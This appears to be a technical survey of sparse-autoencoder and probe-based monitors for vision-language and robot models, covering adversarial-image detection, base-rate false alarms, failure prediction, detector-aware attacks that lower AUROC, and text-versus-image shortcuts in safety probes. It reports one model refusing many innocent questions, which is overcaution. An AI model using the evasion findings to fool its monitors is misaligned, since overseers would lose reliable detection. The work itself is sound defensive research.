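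Combining layers helped SAEgis more than the single-layer results would suggest. In tests of M-Attack on medical images, SAEgis caught 56% of adversarial images using the eleventh encoder block alone, 30% using the projector alone, and 88% using both. Flagging every image caught at either layer alone would have reached at most 86%, even if the two sets had no images in common. The combined detector must therefore also have caught images that fell short of the threshold at both layers.

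This can happen if a detector adds the layers' scores before applying a threshold. Suppose clean scores at each layer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 2% of them exceed 2.05. An image that scores 1.5 at both layers sets off neither layer's alarm. But its total is 3.0, and if the layers vary independently, only 2% of clean images have a total above 2.9.

In the same test, counting active features in the first encoder block alone caught 83% of the tampered images. Adding the projector raised this to 90%, while adding the eleventh block instead lowered it to 79%.

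### How a 2% target became 41%

The case with 41 false alarms came from the projector detector, whose target was two per 100 clean images. The researchers had selected its features with SSA-CWA and set its threshold on the LLaVA collection, then tested it on medical images.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain what such a target guarantees. With n clean images for setting the threshold, they give a new image the value

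p = (1 + number of clean images that look at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is at or below the target. With 100 clean images and a 2% target, the alarm goes off when at most one of the 100 has a count as high as the new image's. If the new image is also clean and comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top two is 2/101, or just under 2%. This holds whatever the detector measures, as long as ties are rare or count against an alarm.

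The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of clean images. For a single set of 100, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(2, 99) distribution, with a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. An operator has about a 9% chance of getting a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 4%. With 1,000 clean images, the standard deviation drops to about 0.4 points.

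Bates and colleagues also developed corrections that give an operator more confidence in their particular set of images. In an example with 1,000 clean images, a correction meant to hold for 90% of such sets raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The detector then raises fewer alarms and misses more attacks.

The 41 false alarms probably occurred because medical images have higher counts than those in the LLaVA collection, so a new medical image is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The researchers' plots show this shift. If the counts follow a bell curve, a rise of 1.8 standard deviations is enough to increase the false-alarm rate from 2% to 40%. Bad luck with the clean images can't explain the result, because with 100 clean images the true false-alarm rate would exceed 10% only about once in 3,000 tries.

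The counts can also shift downward. When the researchers selected the features with M-Attack instead, the same move from LLaVA to medical images lowered the counts and left the threshold too high. The detector raised one false alarm per 100, but recall fell to 66%. An operator therefore can't apply one standard correction for medical images, because the size and direction of the shift depend on which 256 features the detector counts.

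The usual remedy is to reset the threshold using clean images from the setting where the detector will be used. These should include compressed, grainy and sharpened photographs, since features in the first encoder block may respond to fine texture whatever its cause. A higher threshold would lower recall unless the feature counts of adversarial images had also risen. Detectors can meet targets like this in practice. The one in *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), built for simulated robots, stayed well under its 2% target, at 0.39% and 0.71%.

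### How many alarms would be correct

Even a detector that met its 2% target exactly would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 images is adversarial. Among 100,000 images, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are clean. With a recall of 96%, about what the three-layer SAE detector achieved on new datasets, and a false-positive rate of 2%,

correct alarms = 0.96 × 100 = 96

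false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

precision = 96 / (96 + 1,998) = 4.6%

Someone checking these alarms would look at about 21 clean images for every adversarial one. The detector's F1 would be about 9%, compared with 97% on a test set that is half adversarial.

The next table keeps recall at 96% and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms per 100,000 images | Precision |
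|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hypothetical | 100 | 49% |
| 2% | SAEgis's target | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| 7.75% | Three-layer SAE, average on new datasets | 7,742 | 1.2% |
| 41% | Projector only, worst case | 40,959 | 0.2% |

Computer security has long faced this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that these also mislead when a test set contains too many attacks. SAEgis's test sets have this problem because half of their inputs are adversarial.

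In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. A test on 100 clean images can't establish this, because a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-positive rate of almost 3%. Setting the threshold would also take more data. With n clean images, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a target at the exact break-even rate of 0.096% requires at least 1,040 of them.

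The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption. On a service under heavy attack, where 1 image in 10 is adversarial, the same 96% recall and 2% false-positive rate would give 84% precision.

How much false alarms matter also depends on what the system does with flagged images. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) deliberately accept a false-positive rate of 5% in the first stage of their defence. This stage makes ten slightly altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and checks whether the vision encoder represents them all similarly. If it doesn't, the VLM describes the original and every copy. When the descriptions disagree too much, a larger language model combines them into one answer based on what they have in common. A false alarm therefore uses some extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer. SAEgis could serve as such a first stage at a precision of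 4.6%, but an operator who blocked every flagged image would turn away many ordinary users.

### What an alarm indicates

A SAEgis alarm is evidence that someone has tampered with an image, but not that the model has recognised anything harmful. This is because all three layers in the main detector process the image without the user's question, and nothing in the selection step favours features for dangerous content.

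The attacks need not involve harm either. Kadvil and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking attacks, which try to obtain prohibited content, from misleading attacks such as M-Attack, which cause wrong but seemingly harmless answers. A detector set up on M-Attack should flag a holiday photograph with altered pixels but not an unaltered photograph of a bomb.

The detector might also flag jailbreak images that rely on small pixel changes, but that would need a separate test. It would probably miss the mug with the "banana" note, because a handwritten note doesn't add the fine noise that pixel attacks do.

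An alarm also doesn't show that the attack worked, because the count depends only on the image and would be the same whether or not the model described it correctly.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the attacks in SAEgis's experiments were designed to fool a VLM, but none was also designed to evade the detector. The results on unfamiliar attacks therefore don't show how well it would work against an attacker who takes it into account. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends assuming an attacker who studies the system and looks for its weaknesses. More than half of the 30 security papers it reviewed had an at least partly inadequate treatment of such threats.

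The detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far gives some idea of how much this can matter. It compares an image with 70 general text prompts, on subjects such as animals or vehicles, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers for a small classifier. Some of the numbers describe how the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. The table shows the detector's average AUROC on three ordinary attacks and on versions of them that also took the detector into account.

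| Dataset | Ordinary attacks | Attacks adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.793 |
| STL-10 | 0.986 | 0.838 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector rated a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in about one pair in 200 before the attacks were adapted, and in about one pair in five afterwards. The adapted attacks came from a separate experiment with its own settings, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference. Four simpler detectors did worse in that experiment, with average scores between 0.648 and 0.752.

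SAEgis uses different signals, so its losses could be larger or smaller. Work on text models gives some reason for concern. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that deliberate changes to the input could alter SAE features, and concluded that current SAEs aren't robust enough for reliable monitoring. A direct test of SAEgis would measure recall on adapted images while holding false alarms at 2% on clean images from the same source.

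## Features as warning signs of model errors and robot failures

A tampering detector such as SAEgis flags an altered image whether or not it fools the model. Other researchers have used SAE features to predict failures, such as a wrong label or a robot not finishing its task, and can check those predictions against what happened.

### Predicting wrong classifications

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) monitored CLIP while it classified images by picking the class name whose vector best matched the image's. It counted every wrong class as a failure and grouped failures by whether the image was ordinary, corrupted (for example, blurred or noisy) or attacked. Attacked images that CLIP still classified correctly did not count as failures, so the monitor has to predict whether an attack works.

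FailSAE reads each token's vector in the second-to-last layer of the vision encoder and computes the values of 49,152 features. It averages each feature over all tokens and keeps the 300 highest averages. A small neural network then labels the image as correct or as one of the three failure types.

Ma and colleagues trained the system in three stages. They first trained the SAE to reconstruct activations on ImageNet photographs, without failure labels. They then froze the SAE and trained the small network on labelled successes and failures. Finally, they trained both together, adding the network's classification error to the SAE's usual loss. The added term pushes the SAE towards features that separate successes from failures. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. SuperMentor is an existing failure predictor that works from the image itself.

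| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations, no SAE | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| SAE without the third stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

On ImageNet, ordinary SAE features improved on the original activations by 0.056, and training the SAE on failures added another 0.112, so most of the gain came from the failure labels. A fairer comparison would give the original activations an extra layer trained on the same failures. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table how much sparsity itself helps.

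The monitor would still raise many false alarms on varied images. At a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was 32.0% on CIFAR-10 and 64.6% on ImageNet. It also did worse on three other encoders, where its AUROC on ImageNet was between 0.705 and 0.750.

The test images were new, but Ma and colleagues corrupted and attacked them in much the same way as the training images, so the results don't measure how well FailSAE would work against an unfamiliar attack. SAEgis's projector detector lost more than half its recall on unfamiliar attacks.

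The features also indicate what changes when CLIP fails. Ma and colleagues took the 1,000 features most often active in each group of images and counted those tied to particular classes. They found 703 for correct answers, 627 for errors on attacked images and 586 for errors on ordinary images. A drop in class-specific features is therefore a sign of error, but not of an attack in particular, because the drop was larger for ordinary errors.

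Many features had no clear meaning. People found a consistent class in the top images for 25.5% of the 2,458 features with the highest average activation, compared with 18.6% for an SAE trained without failure labels. An operator could therefore get a correct alarm without a readable explanation.

The monitor can also help correct some errors. Ma and colleagues slid a mask across images attacked with a visible patch and kept it in positions where the monitor had high confidence in CLIP's prediction. CLIP then classified 81.2% of these ImageNet images correctly.

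### Detecting objects but missing the danger

Danger often depends on how objects are arranged. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) investigated why VLMs falsely warn that an excavator might hit a worker. Zhou made 355 pairs of edited photographs. The two photographs in each pair differed only in whether the worker was pasted close to the excavator or well away from it.

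Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a hazard in 84.8% of the near images and 76.1% of the far ones. The rate fell to 11.0% when the worker was removed, so its answer seemed to depend mainly on whether a worker and an excavator appeared together. InternVL3.5-8B reported a hazard in all 710 images and in every scene with the worker removed, so an excavator and a question about the hazard were enough for it to report one.

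Zhou trained SAEs on Qwen at the projector, layer 27 of the vision encoder, and layers 0, 15 and 21 of the language model. The best single feature for detecting a worker had an AUROC of 0.857, at the projector, and the best for detecting an excavator had 0.826, at vision layer 27. For telling near from far, the best feature at language layer 21 had an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than guessing.

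The information was present in that layer, however. A linear probe, which adds up all the original activations with learned weights, separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.824. Zhou concludes that the model spreads the relation over many features. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.548 means that the near and far averages are 0.17 standard deviations apart, while 0.824 requires 1.32. Combining n independent features of equal strength increases the separation by a factor of √n, so matching the probe would take

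n = (1.32 / 0.17)² ≈ 60

features as good as the best one. Some of the relation may also lie outside the features altogether, since the SAEs left 16% to 20% of the variance unexplained.

A classifier that combined many features might therefore work, but a monitor that tracked "worker" and "excavator" separately would not. Both features would be active in both images of a pair, so an alarm based on them would repeat the model's mistake.

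The probe's AUROC fell to 0.521 when Zhou tested it on 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius. Probes for the objects still detected a worker in 96.4% of the photographs and an excavator in all of them. The edited pairs had one worker moving along level ground, while real sites have several workers, varied viewpoints and partly hidden machines.

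On the edited pairs, Qwen often gave the wrong answer even though its activations contained the right information. In 154 of its 263 false alarms, the probes correctly indicated both objects and a safe distance. Zhou corrected some answers by shifting the model's activations only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. This raised the share of far images that Qwen called safe to 57.5%, compared with 35.5% for a simple threshold change that caught as many real hazards. The same method changed none of InternVL's answers.

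### Warning that a robot will fail

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, like a VLM, but produces robot movements instead of an answer. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can build up until the robot fails.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks by OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that succeeded in 51.6% of the attempts. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on OpenVLA's layer 0 activations, averaged over the image tokens. They then used the features' average values over 40 steps to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

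They kept 95 of the 500 attempts out of the predictor's training data but trained the SAE on all 500. That training used no outcome labels, so it gave the SAE no direct information about which attempts failed. Training on the test scenes could still have helped the SAE represent them, an advantage that the original activations didn't have.

Even so, the SAE made little difference. Over all test frames, its features had an AUROC of 0.81 and the original activations 0.80.

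A warning is most useful while the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery was no longer possible, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and let OpenVLA continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state from which all four continuations failed, provided that all continuations from later tested states also failed. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for the original activations. With only 25 failures in this comparison, the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

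The next table shows the trade-off for the SAE predictor. Lead is the median time from the alarm to the point of no return, among failures flagged in time. An attempt could last up to 520 steps.

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

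These lead times are approximate. A robot with a 25% chance of success would fail four continuations in a row 32% of the time, so a single tested state can look unrecoverable when it isn't. Requiring failure at every later state reduces this error. The estimates also apply only to OpenVLA, and a person or a better model might have rescued the task later.

Some individual features seemed to track failure. Of the 30 attempts on which feature 480 was strongest, 29 failed, and they covered four tasks. In the cases the researchers inspected, the arm was nearly stationary beside the object it was supposed to move, which an observer could also have noticed on camera.

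Other "failure features" may just identify a difficult task. For three of the four highest-ranked features, the 30 attempts with the strongest activation all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, in which OpenVLA succeeded only 6 times out of 50. If 30 of those 50 attempts were chosen at random, they would include at most one success about 3% of the time. Among 2,048 features, a few could easily match that by chance.

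An SAE may also fail to capture what the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's layer-0 activations with SAE reconstructions that explained 91.1% of the variance. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. At layer 16, the reconstructions explained 99.9% of the variance, and the success rate was still zero. The same test barely affected π0.5, another VLA. Jin and colleagues used different SAEs from Rogers and colleagues, but their result suggests that features at OpenVLA's layer 0 can omit small details that its movements depend on.

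### Named features against original activations

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separated training and test data more strictly. For OpenVLA, they recorded 600 attempts, covering ten tasks from 20 starting positions in each of three simulated collections. They trained the SAEs and the alarm on nine tasks and 12 starting positions, and kept the tenth task and the other eight positions for testing.

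They named features by a fixed rule instead of having people inspect examples. For example, a feature could be called "bowl grasped" if the robot was holding the bowl at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and the name had to meet the same standard on new attempts. The required recall was only 5%, so a correctly named feature could be inactive during most grasps.

The alarm combines five numbers per named feature: whether it is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on or off. Without the activity history, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one OpenVLA collection and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another. The table compares the main version of this alarm with one built on the original activations.

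| Test | Named SAE features | Original activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two alarms performed about equally well. Even the largest gap, in the bell task, is within the uncertainty of the measurements. In simulation with π0.5, the SAE alarm caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the other alarm. It raised false alarms on about three of the 88 successful attempts (3%), compared with about five (6%) for the other. The SAE alarm used 4,425 named features, far more than an operator could follow by eye.

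The test on the real robot was much weaker. The robot made 19 attempts at the pot task and 22 at the cup task, and the confidence intervals for both alarms included chance performance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of the failure. A variant that averaged several alarms caught 8 of the 11 pot failures and raised one false alarm in the eight successes. But Ahmed and colleagues highlighted it as the best of several, so its score is probably too favourable.

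Their alarm, which they trained to recognise a failure already under way, also comes later than the one built by Rogers and colleagues. They dated the start of a failure to either the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. On OpenVLA, the median alarm came 17 to 28 steps after the start of the failure. On π0.5, it came 10 steps after, compared with 25 for an alarm using the original activations. An alarm with this delay may still come soon enough to stop the arm, but it is often too late to save the task.

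Named features were also poor at identifying the type of failure. A language model that used only the record of active features picked the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The concepts covered too few stages of the tasks to distinguish, for example, a missed grasp from a dropped object.

Raising a feature can suppress the movement that its name predicts. In OpenVLA, raising features well above their normal values moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, however, raising a feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of such movements from 36% to 6%, even though the name reliably predicted what the robot was about to do.

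More detailed outcome labels could make failure features more specific. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts attempts into successes, failures with "state hallucination", and failures without it. It classifies features by whether they are more strongly associated with hallucination failures or with successes. Comparing hallucination failures with other failures would help rule out features that only indicate failure in general.

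### Switching an attack on and off

Horiba and colleagues could check features against an even clearer record because they controlled the attack themselves. They placed an adversarial patch in a simulated robot's camera image and switched it on and off during an attempt. Several features in an SAE trained only on clean attempts became more active when the patch was on and less active when it was off.

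They chose one feature by its correlation with the patch's presence in ten separate attempts, favouring features whose correlation exceeded 0.6 in as many attempts as possible. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation, so they didn't rely on the feature for detection. A linear probe on the original activations raises the alarm, and the defence then weakens the feature on every input token:

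h′ = h − g λ z d

Here h is a token's activation vector, z is the feature's value and d is the feature's decoder direction. The gate g is 1 when the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise. λ sets the strength of the subtraction and was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main tests. For example, if g is 1, z is 5 and λ is 0.2, the defence subtracts d from h.

When the patch appeared three times per attempt, for ten frames each time, the probe flagged 82% of the frames with a patch, and 93% of its alarms were correct. The table gives the share of tasks completed. The "gripper picture" was an ordinary image of a robot hand, not optimised as an attack, and the researchers trained a separate probe for it.

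| Model and attack | No defence | Suppressed when probe detects patch | Suppressed all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| π0.5, patch shown 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5, patch shown 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| π0.5, patch always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| π0.5, gripper picture shown 3 times | 30.4% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, gripper picture shown 10 times | 4.4% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
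| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| SmolVLA, patch shown 3 times | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, patch shown 10 times | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| SmolVLA, patch always visible | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The gains against the gripper picture are large. Against the optimised patch, only the increase from 26.0% to 32.4% is too large to be easily explained by chance, given 500 attempts per figure. For SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, the defence may do more harm than good. It lowers the measured success rate by 4.8 points on clean attempts and raises it by 1.4 points when the patch appears ten times. If those differences are accurate, the defence would raise overall success only if more than 77% of attempts were under attack.

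Constantly suppressing the feature lowered π0.5's success on clean attempts by 19.2 points. Subtracting the feature would change nothing if it were zero on clean images, so it must be active even without the patch, and the robot seems to need what it carries. The defence therefore depends heavily on the probe.

The probe trained on the optimised patch also flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, so it was not specific to adversarial patches either. It flagged only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% with a black one, so it probably responds to a noisy texture. In a further test, suppressing some randomly chosen features also improved π0.5's success, though by less than suppressing the selected feature.

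### What the researchers could check

In each of these studies, the researchers had a record of the outcome that didn't depend on the model's activations.

| What the monitor should detect | What the researchers checked it against | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses the wrong class | The dataset's label | Why CLIP was wrong |
| A worker is too close to an excavator | Where Zhou pasted the worker | Whether the distance would be dangerous on a real site |
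| A robot fails its task | The simulator's record, or observation of the real robot | When the failure became unavoidable |
| A patch is visible | The schedule for switching it on and off | Whether it affected the movement at that moment |

Such records still require some judgement, especially about when a failure began. But once researchers have settled on a definition, they can count hits and false alarms without deciding what any feature means.

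No comparable record exists for "safety-relevant computation", because a photograph's label and a model's refusal describe only the input and output, not what the model computed in between. In many of Qwen's false alarms, for example, the probe indicated a safe distance while the answer warned of a hazard. The worker's position shows that the answer was wrong, but not whether the model was "processing danger". A researcher training a monitor to detect such processing would have to choose either the probe or the answer as the correct label.

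Task failure is also a poor proxy for harm. A robot that smoothly follows an instruction to put a metal can in a microwave has succeeded according to the simulator, and a failure monitor should raise no alarm. If the robot instead refused to move, the attempt would time out and count as a failure.

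## Whether a feature responds to image and text together, and whether the model uses it

Researchers can test what a feature's reading means even without a direct record of what a VLM computes. They can remove part of the input to see what the feature responds to, and change the feature to see whether the model's answer depends on it. A feature can respond to image and text together without affecting the answer, or affect the answer while responding to only one of them.

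### Removing the image or the question

A modality counterfactual is a copy of an input with the image or text removed or replaced. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a shallow pond and asks "Can I dive in here?" The table gives invented values for four features that an operator might have labelled "danger".

| Feature | Image and question | Image only | Question only | Neither | Interaction |
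|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last column is

interaction = (image and question) − (image only) − (question only) + (neither)

All four features have the same value on the original input. Feature A responds to the question alone, so it would be just as active if the photograph showed a deep pool. This is a text shortcut, because the text alone produces a value that seems to depend on both the image and the text. Feature B responds to the pond alone, so it would also be active if the user asked for a caption. Feature C adds a contribution from the image to one from the question. It could still work as an alarm with a threshold of 5, because neither contribution alone would trigger it. Only feature D needs both the image and the question to become active.

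The result also depends on what replaces the missing image or text, since even a blank image can make a model refuse more often. A grey image, as in the MMDiff experiments, at least keeps the number of image tokens the same.

### Refusals mostly follow the text

Refusals often depend more on the text than on the image. Li and colleagues compared ten VLMs in August 2026 and found that five refused more than 90% of directly harmful requests, whatever the image. None of the ten refused more often with a harmful image than with an ordinary photograph. When the question was innocent, nine of the ten refused at most about a quarter of the time with a harmful image. Showing the harmful request as text in the image raised that refusal rate in eight models but lowered it in both versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

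Two models reacted more strongly to images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image and 90.9% with an ordinary photograph, but only 76.9% with a harmful image. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with almost any image. It refused 85.6% of harmful requests without an image and 99.3% with an ordinary photograph. It also refused 41.6% of innocent questions when they came with a harmful image.

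The choice of requests may have exaggerated the influence of the text. Li and colleagues selected 472 harmful requests that models reliably refuse when given as text, so the image could do little to increase refusals. The results may differ for requests that models refuse less consistently.

To find out whether the same neurons promote refusal of harmful text and harmful images, the researchers searched each model twice, once with harmful text and once with harmful images paired with a neutral request. Because backup neurons can take over when others are silenced, they silenced each set they found and searched again, for up to three rounds. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model with text but at most nine with images, even though the image search covered more of the network. The table shows the average change in refusals, in percentage points, after silencing each set.

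| Neurons silenced | Harmful request, any image | Neutral request, harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Found with text | −43 | −20 |
| Found with images | +1 | +5 |

The neurons found with text therefore also help the models refuse harmful pictures. Those found with images lowered refusals by 3 to 40 points on pictures from the collection used to find them, but had no consistent effect on other pictures. More than four fifths of the harmful pictures in that collection came from a single dataset, so the search may have found neurons specific to that dataset. A search for SAE features could have the same problem.

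Silencing a neuron can also remove the usual wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. In some models, the number of stock phrases such as "I cannot" fell much more than the number of responses that GPT-4o judged to be refusals.

The lack of single neurons for harmful images doesn't rule out a useful SAE feature, because a feature's direction can combine many neurons. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations and concluded that refusals of harmful text involve about five directions, while refusals of harmful images involve at least 50. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the second figure less clearly than Li and colleagues suggest. Removing one image-related direction lowered refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 points for one random direction. Removing 50 image-related directions lowered refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 points for 50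 random ones. The advantage over random removal therefore grew only from 25 to 28 points.

### Benchmarks that need only half the input

A classifier will also learn to ignore the image or the text if the other alone is enough to separate its training examples. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested five public benchmarks for such shortcuts. In three of them (MOSSBench, VLGuard and MMSafeAware), a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe examples using only coarse colour statistics, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00.

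Colour helped little with the other two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench. MSSBench comes from *Multimodal Situational Safety* and includes the pond and pool example. But a linear probe that used only the image tokens reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on new images from these two benchmarks. The image came before the request, so the probe had no access to what the user asked. In the part of MSSBench that the researchers tested, each of the 578 images had the same label for every request, so a probe could predict the label from the image alone.

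Zhang and colleagues then tested probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed both the image and the text. Replacing the request changed between 6% and 32% of these probes' predictions. But when they trained new probes with and without the request, including it raised AUROC by at most 0.017 and often lowered it. A feature's response to different text is therefore weak evidence that it has combined the text with the image.

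Using the same images for safe and unsafe examples creates the opposite problem, because a probe can then tell them apart from the text alone. One test paired each of 198 images with one harmless and one harmful request. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B given a plain grey picture in place of each image reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.939 for a probe given the real images. The grey-picture probe also did well on the 133 pairs without obvious hazard words, probably because harmful and harmless requests were phrased differently.

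To rule out both shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues built groups of four examples from MSSBench.

| | User asks for a description | User asks about an action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | Safe | Safe |
| Hazardous scene | Safe | Unsafe |

A probe that uses only the image gives both hazardous-scene examples the same score, so at best it ranks the unsafe one first half the time. Its AUROC would look much better, at (1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 0.83, because the unsafe example scores higher than both safe-scene examples and ties with the other hazardous-scene example. The same applies to a probe that uses only the text.

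At the second of four depths they tested, probes ranked the unsafe example first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B. The activations must therefore contain information about both the scene and the request, but not necessarily a combined representation of the danger. When the researchers processed the image and the text separately and gave a probe both sets of activations, it still ranked the unsafe example first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups, respectively.

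Simple addition can produce this result. If a hazardous scene adds one point and a request about an action adds another, the unsafe example scores 2 and the other three score 1, 1 and 0. Feature C from the pond example would pass this test even though its interaction is zero.

The joint probes did worse near the end of the model. At the deepest layer tested, they ranked the unsafe example first in 83.1% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 55.6% for SmolVLM2, both lower than for probes on the separately processed inputs. An operator who placed a monitor there, assuming the model had finished combining the inputs by then, could lose much of the signal.

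How researchers split the data can also make a monitor look better than it is. When they split MSSBench by request, 58.5% of its examples shared an image across training and test data. On that split, an image-token probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of unsafe examples with a target of 5% false alarms. It caught 29.9% when all the test images were new. On a different benchmark, AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.67 because the probes barely scored unsafe examples higher than safe ones. Resetting the threshold there reduced false alarms but couldn't improve the ranking.

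These experiments all used linear probes, but a search for SAE features on one of these benchmarks could also find features that respond to colour or phrasing.

### Separating the combination from its parts

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both what SAE features respond to and what happens when those features change. They studied LlavaGuard, a VLM built to judge whether images are safe, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose VLM. Their examples came from the MDIT-Bench benchmark and were harmless, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic. Implicit toxicity can arise from an image and a text that each look harmless alone.

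For each example, they averaged the activations of all tokens at layer 24 into one vector. They trained a dense probe, in this case a small neural network, to predict the class from this vector. They trained a second probe on what they call the interaction residual:

r = h_o − h_v − h_t + μ

Here h_o is the vector for the original image and text, h_v is the vector for the image alone, and h_t is the vector for the text alone. μ is the average vector for harmless examples with both image and text. If the image and the text only add separate contributions, as in feature C, the subtraction leaves the same residual for every example, so the probe cannot tell the examples apart.

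The table shows each probe's accuracy on a random test set and on a test set of groups of examples held out from training. The last two columns give the average probability the probe assigned to "implicitly toxic" for implicitly toxic examples after the researchers removed the image or the text.

| Model and probe | Random test set | New groups | Score without image | Score without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
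| LlavaGuard, dense | 91.3% | 33.4% | 0.870 | 0.000 |
| LlavaGuard, residual | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5, dense | 87.7% | 88.2% | 0.824 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5, residual | 63.0% | 64.2% | 0.716 | 0.600 |

LlavaGuard's dense probe fell to about chance for three equally common classes. Its residual probe worked just as well on new groups and scored 0.862 with both inputs but 0.017 without the image. Some of this drop may come from the residual formula, which subtracts whatever the text alone produces. But the high accuracy on new groups shows that the residual still contained information about the class.

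Qwen3.5's dense probe stayed accurate on new groups, but its score for implicit toxicity was 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it, so it detected implicit harm just as strongly from the text alone. A test on new groups can't reveal a text shortcut that works in every group, so an operator also needs modality counterfactuals to find one.

It's unclear whether this shortcut comes from Qwen3.5 or from the benchmark. If the wording of MDIT-Bench reveals the class, a probe can predict it without using the image, even if the model represents the combination of image and text well. Groups of four examples like those built by Zhang and colleagues would help separate the two explanations. The results also can't show why the readings from LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5 differ, because the models differ in both training and purpose, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

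### Ranking features by interaction

The researchers next trained a TopK autoencoder on the averaged vectors from each model, with 16,384 features, of which 128 could be active. They applied the same subtraction to the activation a_f of each feature f:

Δ_f = a_f(o) − a_f(v) − a_f(t) + μ_f

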